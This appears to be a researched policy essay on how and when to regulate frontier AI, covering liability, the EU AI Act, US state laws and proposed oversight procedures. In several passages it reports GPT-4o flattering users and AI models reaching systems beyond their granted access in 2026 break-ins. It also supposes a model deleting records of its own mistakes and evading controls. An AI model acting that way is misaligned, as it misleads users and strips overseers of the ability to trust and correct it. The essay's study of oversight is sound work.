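OpenAI calls its version of the argument "iterative deployment". The company releases a model, watches what people do with it, fixes what goes wrong, then releases a stronger one. In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), OpenAI argued that laboratory research cannot predict all the ways people will use or abuse a model, and that society needs time to adjust to each step. The policy covers how a company releases models, not how governments should regulate them, but if developers can't predict the misuse of their own models, legislators probably can't either.

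OpenAI's early experience supports this. Before it released the language model GPT-3 in 2020, much of the concern was about political disinformation. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that OpenAI later stopped hundreds of people misusing the model for a much wider range of purposes, such as promoting dubious medical products through spam and acting out racist fantasies. If a law against AI disinformation had been passed in 2020, it would have missed much of this misuse.

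A later case is more ambiguous. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and users found within days that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days after finishing its release. The company's standard tests and small trials with users had looked good, so real use did reveal the problem. But according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), before release some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, and the company had no test for flattery. An outside overseer might have made OpenAI take those doubts seriously, but it is hard to imagine a legislature writing a rule against flattery in advance.

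Using a technology doesn't always reveal its harms, even when they affect millions of people. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make this point in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. After a car crash, investigators can usually tell whether the car was at fault. But researchers still disagree about what harm social media has done, and regulators have been slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media. They therefore want governments to collect evidence actively, through transparency requirements and mandatory reports of harmful events, which are themselves early rules.

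### Rules aimed at the wrong target

Narayanan and Kapoor are the strongest academic source for the claim that early rules target the wrong risks. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity and the internet did, because organizations adopt new tools slowly. They also agree with the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens that rules based on predicted risks are poorly suited to AI.

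One reason Narayanan and Kapoor give is that a model often lacks the information needed to determine whether a task is harmful. For example, when a criminal uses AI to trick a company's employee by email, the model reads public profiles and writes a persuasive message, as it would for an honest marketing department. Only the criminal's own software contains the whole plan. A rule that made the model refuse such tasks would also block the marketing department, so Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defenses in email filters, browsers and staff training.

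They also object to laws that label whole fields "high-risk". In hiring, for instance, one program may decide who gets an interview while another only turns scanned application forms into text. Those two tasks may differ in risk far more than hiring does from a field the law doesn't regulate.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law journal article, argues more broadly that "the instinct to legislate outruns its justification". American encryption policy is an example. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan write that the federal government restricted exports of encryption software because criminals could use it, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online shopping and banking.

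Narayanan and Kapoor still support some early government action. They call regulation versus innovation a false tradeoff, much as the legal scholar Anu Bradford did in 2024. They oppose early restriction of models and instead propose resilience, meaning work done before a shock to limit the damage, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They concede in the 2026 essay that governments have done too little of this. That weakens their case, because they offer resilience as the alternative to restricting models, and a government that does neither is simply waiting.

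The essays also address some harms less fully than others. A review on the legal scholarship site Jotwell notes that the argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that gradual effects so far don't show that AI is like earlier technologies. This is a fair criticism of the inference, though the reply accepts that the policy conclusions may be right anyway.

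Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that an AI system with the wrong goal would cause a catastrophe, because an organization would make it prove itself on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. This assumes that the organization controls what the system can reach, but in the 2026 break-ins, OpenAI's models got onto the internet and into Hugging Face's systems, although OpenAI had not given them access to either.

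### Europe's moving timetable

The EU's AI Act is the main test of the claim that early rules aim at the wrong targets. The European Commission's draft of April 2021 sorted AI systems by use and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, and lawmakers had to add duties for the models behind such products. They did so before the act became law in August 2024, but the original draft would have largely missed the most important AI products of the decade.

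The act's duties were to apply in stages. The Digital Omnibus, the amendment that postponed the high-risk duties, entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review.

| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| First banned practices, such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
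| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Ban on "nudification" apps | Not in the act | December 2, 2026 |

The postponement became law six days before the largest group of high-risk duties was due to take effect. A major reason was that the European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that set out how companies can comply. Careful companies had already spent money preparing for the original deadline, and supporters of waiting can fairly call that a cost of legislating early.

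But the postponement doesn't show that the duties were aimed at the wrong harms. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental hiring program because it marked down résumés that mentioned women's activities. The EU's high-risk duties for hiring software will now apply nine years after that report, so the act comes late for this kind of harm. Its drafters had real cases to work from, and the delay came from the slow work of turning general duties into instructions engineers can follow. A legislature that waited for more evidence would still have to do that work.

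The ban on nudification apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, is close to what advocates of regulating after deployment recommend. Lawmakers saw a particular harm from apps already in use and wrote a narrow rule against it. But they took a long time to act. An app called DeepNude did this to photographs of women in 2019. In 2023, boys in the Spanish town of Almendralejo made fake nudes of more than 20 girls. The act that became law the following year required labels on deepfakes but did not ban these apps. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, had produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days.

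The ban, which also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, began to apply on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. It came more than seven years after DeepNude and can't retrieve images that people have already copied. One argument for late rules is that the amendment took only about eight months from proposal to law, so Europe can legislate quickly once it decides to. But the evidence had been available for years before Europe made that decision.

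### What heavy rules have cost

The best evidence for the claim that delay denies people benefits comes from medicine. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in Europe, Congress required drug companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe. It also removed the time limit on reviews by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) examined whether consumers had gained from these changes.

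The economist Sam Peltzman first estimated how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the law. He fitted a statistical model to the years from 1948 to 1962, using the number of prescriptions sold, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already developed. For the years after 1962, the model predicted about 41 new chemical entities (drugs with a formula nobody had sold before) a year. Companies introduced 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970, down from 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962.

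A fall of that size could still be good for patients if the missing drugs were useless. Peltzman therefore checked whether the drugs that passed the new test were better than the older ones. He used a list of drugs that experts chose for Illinois's public assistance program to pay for. It included 31% of the drugs introduced between 1946 and 1962 and 27% of those from 1964 to 1970, a difference that chance could easily explain. He calculated that consumers lost far more by going without effective drugs than they saved on ineffective ones, and that the net cost to them was like a tax of 5% to 10% on drug purchases.

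Critics have objected that the decline began before the law. Introductions had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before Congress acted. Peltzman replied that his model explained nearly all of the earlier fall, but the model rests on only 15 yearly observations. His finding that useless drugs were a minor problem also looks less secure given later FDA rulings. By 1984 the agency had ruled on 3,443 products from before the 1962 law and found 1,051 of them ineffective, although many were combinations of older drugs, which Peltzman had mostly left out.

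The biggest limitation of Peltzman's study for AI is that it measured the cost of adding proof of effectiveness to an existing safety review. Peltzman set drug safety itself aside in this paper. American law had required the safety review since 1938, and that review kept thalidomide off the American market. Few AI proposals would make developers prove that a model is useful, so the study is a poor guide to what a first safety check would cost.

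Delay can be expensive. The economist Casey Mulligan estimated that a half-year delay in approving COVID-19 vaccines cost the United States about a trillion dollars, according to a summary of his work by the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago. This was an extreme case, in which a highly effective product was ready while thousands of people were dying. Delaying an AI system that finds a cure might be comparable, but delaying a slightly better chatbot by six months would not be.

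Software is closer to AI than drugs are. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts the use of personal data, took effect in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate of new arrivals fell by 47.2%.

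Most of the apps that disappeared had few users, so the loss of new apps matters more. Developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so when fewer apps are created, the public misses out on some that would have been popular. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations fell nearly as much as the number of new apps overall. From this, Janßen and colleagues estimated that consumer surplus, the value people get from apps beyond what they pay for them, would fall by 32% in the long run.

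Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, dispute the causal claim. They point out that Google began removing outdated and low-quality apps at about the same time, that the total number of apps in Apple's store showed no similar drop, and that the study had no control group. These objections badly weaken the figure for disappearing apps. They weaken the figure for new apps less, because arrivals in Apple's store also fell by about half, which Google's cleanup cannot explain. But Janßen and colleagues acknowledge that the GDPR's worldwide reach makes it hard to find apps it didn't affect, so some other change in the market could have slowed arrivals in both stores. Their estimate also leaves out any gains in privacy.

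The study is often cited against early regulation, but the GDPR took effect ten years after the big app stores opened, and some of the harm it did came from that delay. Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German app developers, and one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs. If developers had known the rules from the start, they could have built their apps to comply or chosen not to build them. The study is decent evidence that heavy rules reduce innovation, but it is not a reason for a government to postpone a rule it will eventually impose anyway.

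### Who can afford the rules

Much of the cost of complying with regulation is fixed. Spending $2 million on lawyers and audits would take 20% of the revenue of a company that brings in $10 million a year, but 0.02% for one that brings in $10 billion. Early rules may therefore protect the largest AI companies from competitors. For example, larger drug companies were already better than smaller ones at developing new drugs in the late 1950s, and their advantage was greater after the 1962 law. Economists found that just after the GDPR took effect, websites used about 15% fewer outside technology suppliers, and the market for these suppliers became about 17% more concentrated. The drop in suppliers was temporary.

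A stronger accusation is regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to serve themselves. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). A rule that limits competition is worth a great deal to a few companies, who will work hard to get it, while its cost to each consumer is too small to notice. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" after the company supported a safety law in California.

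That law is a poor example of regulatory capture, because it reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Anthropic was asking for duties that its smaller rivals would escape. Exempting smaller developers creates a different problem, since they can publish dangerous models too. A rule based on what a model can do would close that gap, but it would again burden small companies.

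Stigler's theory also gives little support to waiting. Companies have more money and more customers to mobilize once their products are established, so a legislature that waits will face stronger lobbying when it acts. Large incumbent companies often want delay too. The heads of Airbus and ASML, for example, asked the EU to pause the AI Act. The risk of capture is a good reason to examine who wrote a rule and whom it exempts, whenever the rule is made.

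### When the threat of a lawsuit is enough

The most important claim in the argument for regulating after deployment is that courts already deter harm. If they do, waiting to regulate doesn't leave companies free to be careless. A company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to prevent them, even if no official inspects it.

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, set out the standard comparison in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, which he circulated in 1983 and published in 1984. He used four tests:

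- **Knowledge.** Liability works better when companies understand their risks better than officials do, because each company can then choose precautions that fit its own product.
- **Ability to pay.** A company that could never pay for all the harm it might do has too little reason to prevent it.
- **Likelihood of a suit.** Victims may not sue if the harm is hard to trace or spread thinly over many people.
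- **Administrative cost.** Courts cost money only after someone is hurt, while regulators have to check everyone. But lawsuits are expensive. In an encyclopedia article on *liability for accidents* (2008), Shavell cites estimates that the system uses up a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives.

A medical chatbot might sometimes recommend the wrong dose of a drug, and a general-purpose model might help terrorists make and release a dangerous virus.

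| Shavell's test | Faulty medical chatbot | Catastrophic misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows the risk? | Mostly the developer, which has the records of conversations | The developer knows the model, and the government knows more about terrorists and viruses |
| Can the developer pay? | A large one usually can | No |
| Will victims sue? | Some will, but many will never connect the injury with the advice | Perhaps, but they may be unable to prove that the model made the difference |
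| What does administration cost? | A lot per case, but only after an injury | Courts cost nothing before the attack, while inspections cost money every year |

Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), turns two of the tests into mathematics. Let *x* be what a company spends on precautions, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *h* the harm if one happens. Society wants the lowest possible total of

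*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*

If *q* is the probability that victims sue and *y* is everything the company owns, a company that faces only liability will instead minimize

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

In the last term, the company pays the cost of the harm or everything it owns, whichever is less. The two totals are equal only if victims always sue and the company can always pay in full.

Suppose the chatbot causes $200 million of harm a year, and a safeguard costing $60 million would halve it. The safeguard is worth buying because it prevents $100 million of harm. But if victims sue over only one injury in ten, it saves the company just $10 million in damages, and a company that cares only about money won't buy it. Courts could in principle correct this by multiplying damages by 1/*q*, which is ten here, but the multiplier might have to be much larger. A 1991 study of New York hospitals by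 Russell Localio and colleagues found that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence filed a claim, and a 2% rate would require damages of 50 times the harm.

In the case of the virus, by contrast, a multiplier cannot help, because the unmultiplied damages would already bankrupt the developer. Suppose an attack would do $1 trillion of harm and the developer owns $50 billion. A safeguard that costs $30 million a year and reduces the yearly probability of an attack by one in 10,000 would be worth $100 million a year to society. Even if every victim sued and won, it would be worth only $5 million a year to the developer, which cannot lose more than it has. Shavell's remedies for this problem include safety regulation, criminal liability and a requirement that companies hold a minimum amount of assets before doing something dangerous.

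He concluded that activities that pose large hazards to health or the environment ought to face direct regulation. In his model, the two tools often work best together because a regulator who can't see each company's risk has to set one standard for all of them, which will be too strict for some and too lax for others. If companies also face lawsuits, the regulator can set a lower standard and let the threat of paying damages push the riskier companies above it. When that threat is weak enough, as in the virus case, lawsuits add nothing and regulation alone has to control the risk.

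So existing law is a reasonable first defense against the chatbot and a very weak one against the virus. The best remaining argument for waiting is that regulators may not know enough to set a useful standard. Shavell assumes a regulator that doesn't know each company's risk but does know how risks vary across the industry, and nobody knows that for AI catastrophes. Narayanan and Kapoor reject probability estimates for such events altogether, because there are no similar past cases to count. If they are right, a regulator may well set a useless standard. But that uncertainty doesn't make liability any stronger, because a court still can't deter a company with damages it could never pay.

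### Suits and subpoenas in 2026

American authorities are now applying existing law to AI companies. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either helped with or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms. The company says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

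The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, is also investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. It began the investigation over the summer and confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed both companies (CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month (2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

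This supports the claim that authorities can act without an AI statute. Misleading consumers was illegal long before chatbots existed, and the FTC is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices. There are also signs of deterrence. Anthropic has said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how its models are designed. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, a month after the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued the company.

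The same cases show how late this kind of enforcement comes. Florida sued three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, when hundreds of millions of people were already using it. A court may take years more to decide whether the allegations are true and whether the chatbot caused the injuries, which is especially hard to prove in a suicide. Consumer law is also poorly suited to some dangers. It lets the FTC examine whether a company misled its customers about safety, but the organizations whose systems Claude entered by mistake weren't dealing with Anthropic as customers, and Anthropic had told them nothing.

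### Whether states may act first

Several American states have passed AI laws, some of which apply before any harm occurs. Companies and many Republicans want Congress to override these laws with federal law. *The high price of regulating AI* argues that the states have rejected Thierer's approach in favor of broad compliance requirements.

Attempts to preempt state AI laws have so far failed in Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year freeze on those laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, has since contested every such federal move. Its legal position is strong because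 an executive order cannot repeal a state law. Only Congress, or an agency using power that Congress has given it, can override one.

The most serious attempt at a compromise came in June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill in the House of Representatives. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the 269-page draft would stop states from enforcing laws on AI development for three years, while OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year. It would also write existing federal AI programs into law, according to *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes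 a safety group complaining that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) reported that by September members of Congress had become more willing to regulate AI development but were unlikely to do so quickly. State laws therefore remain in force. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, published on December 7, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the Democrats' gains in the November elections, though she thinks a federal standard and tougher oversight have become more likely.

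Regular audits of frontier developers are a form of early oversight, so the Obernolte and Trahan draft would have moved some of that oversight from the states to the federal government. A freeze on state laws with no audits would be much closer to permissionless innovation. How well it worked would depend on which laws it covered. If it covered the consumer protection laws that attorneys general use after someone is hurt, it would remove part of the enforcement that makes waiting to regulate defensible.

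## What oversight alongside development requires

Under the Obernolte and Trahan draft, developers would be audited twice a year on fixed dates. A model can change a great deal in six months, so people who want oversight to keep pace with capability usually tie checks to events, such as the start of a training run or a jump in test scores. Some Chinese researchers picture the goal as a 45-degree line, with safety rising as fast as capability. To put that goal into practice, somebody has to decide before a model fails a test what to measure, who sees the result, which finding stops the work and who can restart it.

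### From a 2024 proposal to state law

Most of the current ideas appeared in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 *Science* article by Bengio and colleagues. Four of its 25 authors worked in China: Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang at Tsinghua University, and Gao Qiqi at the East China University of Political Science and Law. The article estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications dealt with safety, and called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

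No legislature took up the spending target, and it would be hard to enforce. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is safety work, but it also improves the product, so a company could reach a third largely by relabeling research it already does.

The article also called for "if-then" commitments, in which a company states in advance what safeguards it will add if a test finds a particular dangerous ability. It asked for safety cases, in which a developer argues from evidence that a system's risks are acceptably low. It also called for governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable future systems, and to halt it.

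American states have since adopted mainly the parts that involve disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers above its revenue threshold must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and a report on each new frontier model when they deploy it. They must also send the state's emergency services office a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from using their models internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

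New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. After amendments in 2026, it mostly follows California's law, though it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned large developers from deploying frontier models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban. Neither state's law lets officials block a model's release, while China requires companies to file public AI services with the authorities before releasing them.

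The computing threshold may already be out of date. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. If his totals include everything that California counts, such as later fine-tuning, the state's law doesn't require a report on those models. Anthropic publishes reports anyway, but a less willing company could choose not to. Startups, on the other hand, dispute whether revenue thresholds spare them the burden of frontier bills, according to Lawfare.

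### One model from training to use

A fuller procedure for Northlight, the invented company with a frontier model to train, would involve the steps below. No country requires all of these steps, which combine the *Science* proposals with ideas and practices from late 2026.

| Stage | What to measure | Who sees the results | What stops the work | Who can lift the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to train | Forecast abilities, security of the weights, unsolved problems in the last model | Outside evaluators inside Northlight, and a government agency | Security too weak for the forecast abilities | The agency, once Northlight has fixed the weakness |
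| Internal deployment | Skill at hacking, biology and AI research; attempts to evade controls | The same people | The model leaves its test environment or hides what it did | The agency, after hearing the evaluators |
| Public release | How often expert attackers get past the safeguards | The agency in full, the public in a redacted report | Attackers reliably get dangerous help | The agency, perhaps for a narrower release |
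| Use | Incidents, misuse, abilities that users discover | The agency, and anyone the model has harmed | An incident contradicts the case for release | The agency, with an appeal to a court |

The last column is the least settled part of any such scheme. A stop that Northlight's chief executive can lift is only advice, but if nobody can lift it, one faulty test could end a project worth billions. The person who decides whether to lift a stop should have no stake in the product and should have to give written reasons by a deadline. Without a deadline, an agency could in effect impose a ban by never answering.

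Before training, there is no model to test, so overseers have to rely on forecasts and on the state of the company's defenses. Pausing at this stage is practical. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, by at least six weeks to better protect the new model's weights and improve the model's alignment. No incident had forced the delay, and Anthropic alone judged whether six weeks was enough.

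Internal deployment needs the closest attention because it is where the 2026 break-ins happened and where a model can start helping to build its successor. In the extreme case, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better AI systems without human guidance. Anthropic now waits 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research that would improve future models. Constantin notes that Anthropic introduced this wait weeks after saying it had reached its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

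Suppose that on the third day of such a wait, Northlight's evaluators find that the model has deleted records of its own mistakes. They could no longer trust any later test, because they rely on those records. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, argued in October 2026 that companies should protect the tools that record AI behavior as carefully as any critical security system. Northlight would have to store the records where the model can't reach them and rerun the tests before allowing the research use.

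Testing at release should determine whether outsiders can misuse the model despite its safeguards. In September, METR published a summary of its pre-deployment tests of Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic has since paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. If Northlight plans to publish its weights, the release test has to be much stricter, because monitoring could then reveal misuse but not stop it.

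Monitoring depends on a clear definition of what to report. Bastians and Herbosch, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, point out that European guidance counts breaches related to the model itself as serious cybersecurity breaches, which would include a model copying its own weights out of the company. This is a more useful trigger for reporting than a number of deaths, because a company can report the copying before anyone gets hurt.

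The order in which governments build all this also matters. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that OpenAI's policy framework presents its obligations as a list, though they form a sequence with unstated prerequisites. The same is true of Northlight's table. An agency can't sensibly block a release until it has a test it trusts and staff who can run it.

### Amodei's plan for Congress

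Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made the most detailed legislative proposal, and over 2026 the controls he proposed moved to earlier stages of a model's development. In June, he argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency laws were no longer enough. He wanted the government to block or reverse the release of models that failed safety tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In September he called for a slowdown, and by November he wanted the government to be able to block a training run inside a company.

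Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, bases the proposed law on five principles. The technology commentator Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, describes how they would work:

- Companies would assess the risks of every frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or testers they license, would check models for dangers in biology, hacking, loss of control and national security, with power to block a release or a training run.
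- Outside evaluators would work inside companies with access like an employee's.
- A company would wait before using a much stronger model to build the next one. Amodei suggests perhaps 60 to 90 days, against the 14 that Anthropic has adopted.
- An agency would hold back models that reached set levels of capability without matching safety and security. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power, because it rewards companies for making models safer.

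Parekh says the second and fifth principles together come close to a license to train, because the agency could act without an imminent danger. This oversight would not replace the courts. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and agrees with Amodei's view that obeying the new law should not protect companies from liability. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei also wants federal law mainly to set minimum standards that states can exceed.

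*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) called the plan's reception outside Anthropic chilly. David Sacks again complained of "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). His charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. Anthropic already hosts evaluators and can afford more testing, which a new competitor might struggle to pay for. But the waiting period would give rivals two or three months to catch up with whichever company had just pulled ahead, so a company trying to protect its lead wouldn't ask for it. Capture would do the most damage in setting the capability thresholds, because whoever writes them decides which company has to stop. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. That helps, but a company can lobby an open process too.

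The US government has so far preferred voluntary commitments from AI companies. In September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

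### A limit on capability

On the day Amodei published his plan, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different one. Their *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. To pass each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to one that didn't.

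They do suggest a way to measure capability, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had proposed a week earlier. A language model learns in pretraining to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. Let *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on be the probabilities it gives to the tokens that actually come next in a text of *N* tokens. Its loss is

*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*, where *n* = *N*

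and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power *L*. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI measures this on internal code that it keeps out of training. Its loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and its models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). With natural logarithms, that is a fall in perplexity from about 2.7 to 2.1. The change looks tiny beside the change in what the models can do.

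One advantage of perplexity for concurrent oversight is that a developer can calculate it at any point in pretraining, long before there is a product to test. Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But he objects to using it as a limit because it doesn't measure what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards successful answers. The Rupture Brief gives his example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, which have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on a broader index of capability. A cap on loss would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns may be the more dangerous path.

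Ivanov concludes in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that such a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. The paper looked at open-weight reasoning models whose underlying pretrained models had the same perplexity. Their scores on a general capability index still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. The real effect would probably be smaller, since companies under a cap would move their money and researchers into whatever it didn't cover. Ivanov isn't sure that the result carries over to the leading closed models.

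Each company also measures loss on its own private code, so a score of 0.75 at OpenAI is not comparable to a score of 0.75 at Anthropic. An independent body could hold a common test set, but a cap would give companies a reason to score badly on it, for instance by leaving some useful data until a later phase of training. Perplexity would work better as a signal for when to run more thorough tests than as a cap, because companies would gain less from gaming it.

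### When the tests fall behind

Every stage of Northlight's procedure depends on tests, and developers improve models faster than anyone improves the tests. In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The review did not find that the risk was high, but a weak argument is a poor basis for letting work continue. METR later published an updated review that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make, so outside review at least led to revisions.

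Overseers can allow for the lag by setting the threshold for stopping below the dangerous level. Suppose a dangerous skill doubles every four months and careful testing takes two. When the results arrive, the newest version of the model may be 2^(2/4), or about 1.4, times as skilled as the tested version. If the real danger begins at a score of 100, the threshold has to be about 70. Faster doubling or slower testing requires a larger margin, and at some point the threshold is so low that many harmless models reach it.

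Tests that find no failures can also mislead. If 300 separate attacks all fail, evaluators can be about 95% confident that the safeguard lets through fewer than 1% of such attacks, because 0.99^300 is roughly 0.05. But they can't rule out a rate of 0.5%, which would produce 300 failed attacks about 22% of the time. At that rate, if criminals made 100,000 attempts, about 500 would succeed. Real attackers also learn from one another, so the number could be higher.

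This objection is strong against treating a passed test as proof of safety, but weaker against using tests to decide how tightly to control a model. Northlight can respond to poor or outdated test results by keeping its model's access narrow, and basic checks such as watching the logs don't depend on those results.

### When the developer holds the evidence

Until recently, outside evaluators saw only what companies chose to show them. METR once had to publish *Clarifying METR's auditing role* to explain that it hadn't audited anything and didn't claim to provide meaningful oversight. By October 2025, METR had more information. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its report for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), but the reviewers still had to take many of the company's answers on trust.

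Independent evaluators now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access like that of its own employees and compared them to bank examiners who work on the premises. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

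Of these limits, delay may matter most. If evaluators find a problem before release and their report appears two months later, millions of people will already be using the model when the public learns why the company should have waited. A simple remedy would be to let evaluators send urgent findings straight to a regulator, even if the company opposes publishing them. But every outsider with deep access also gives thieves another way in. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems.

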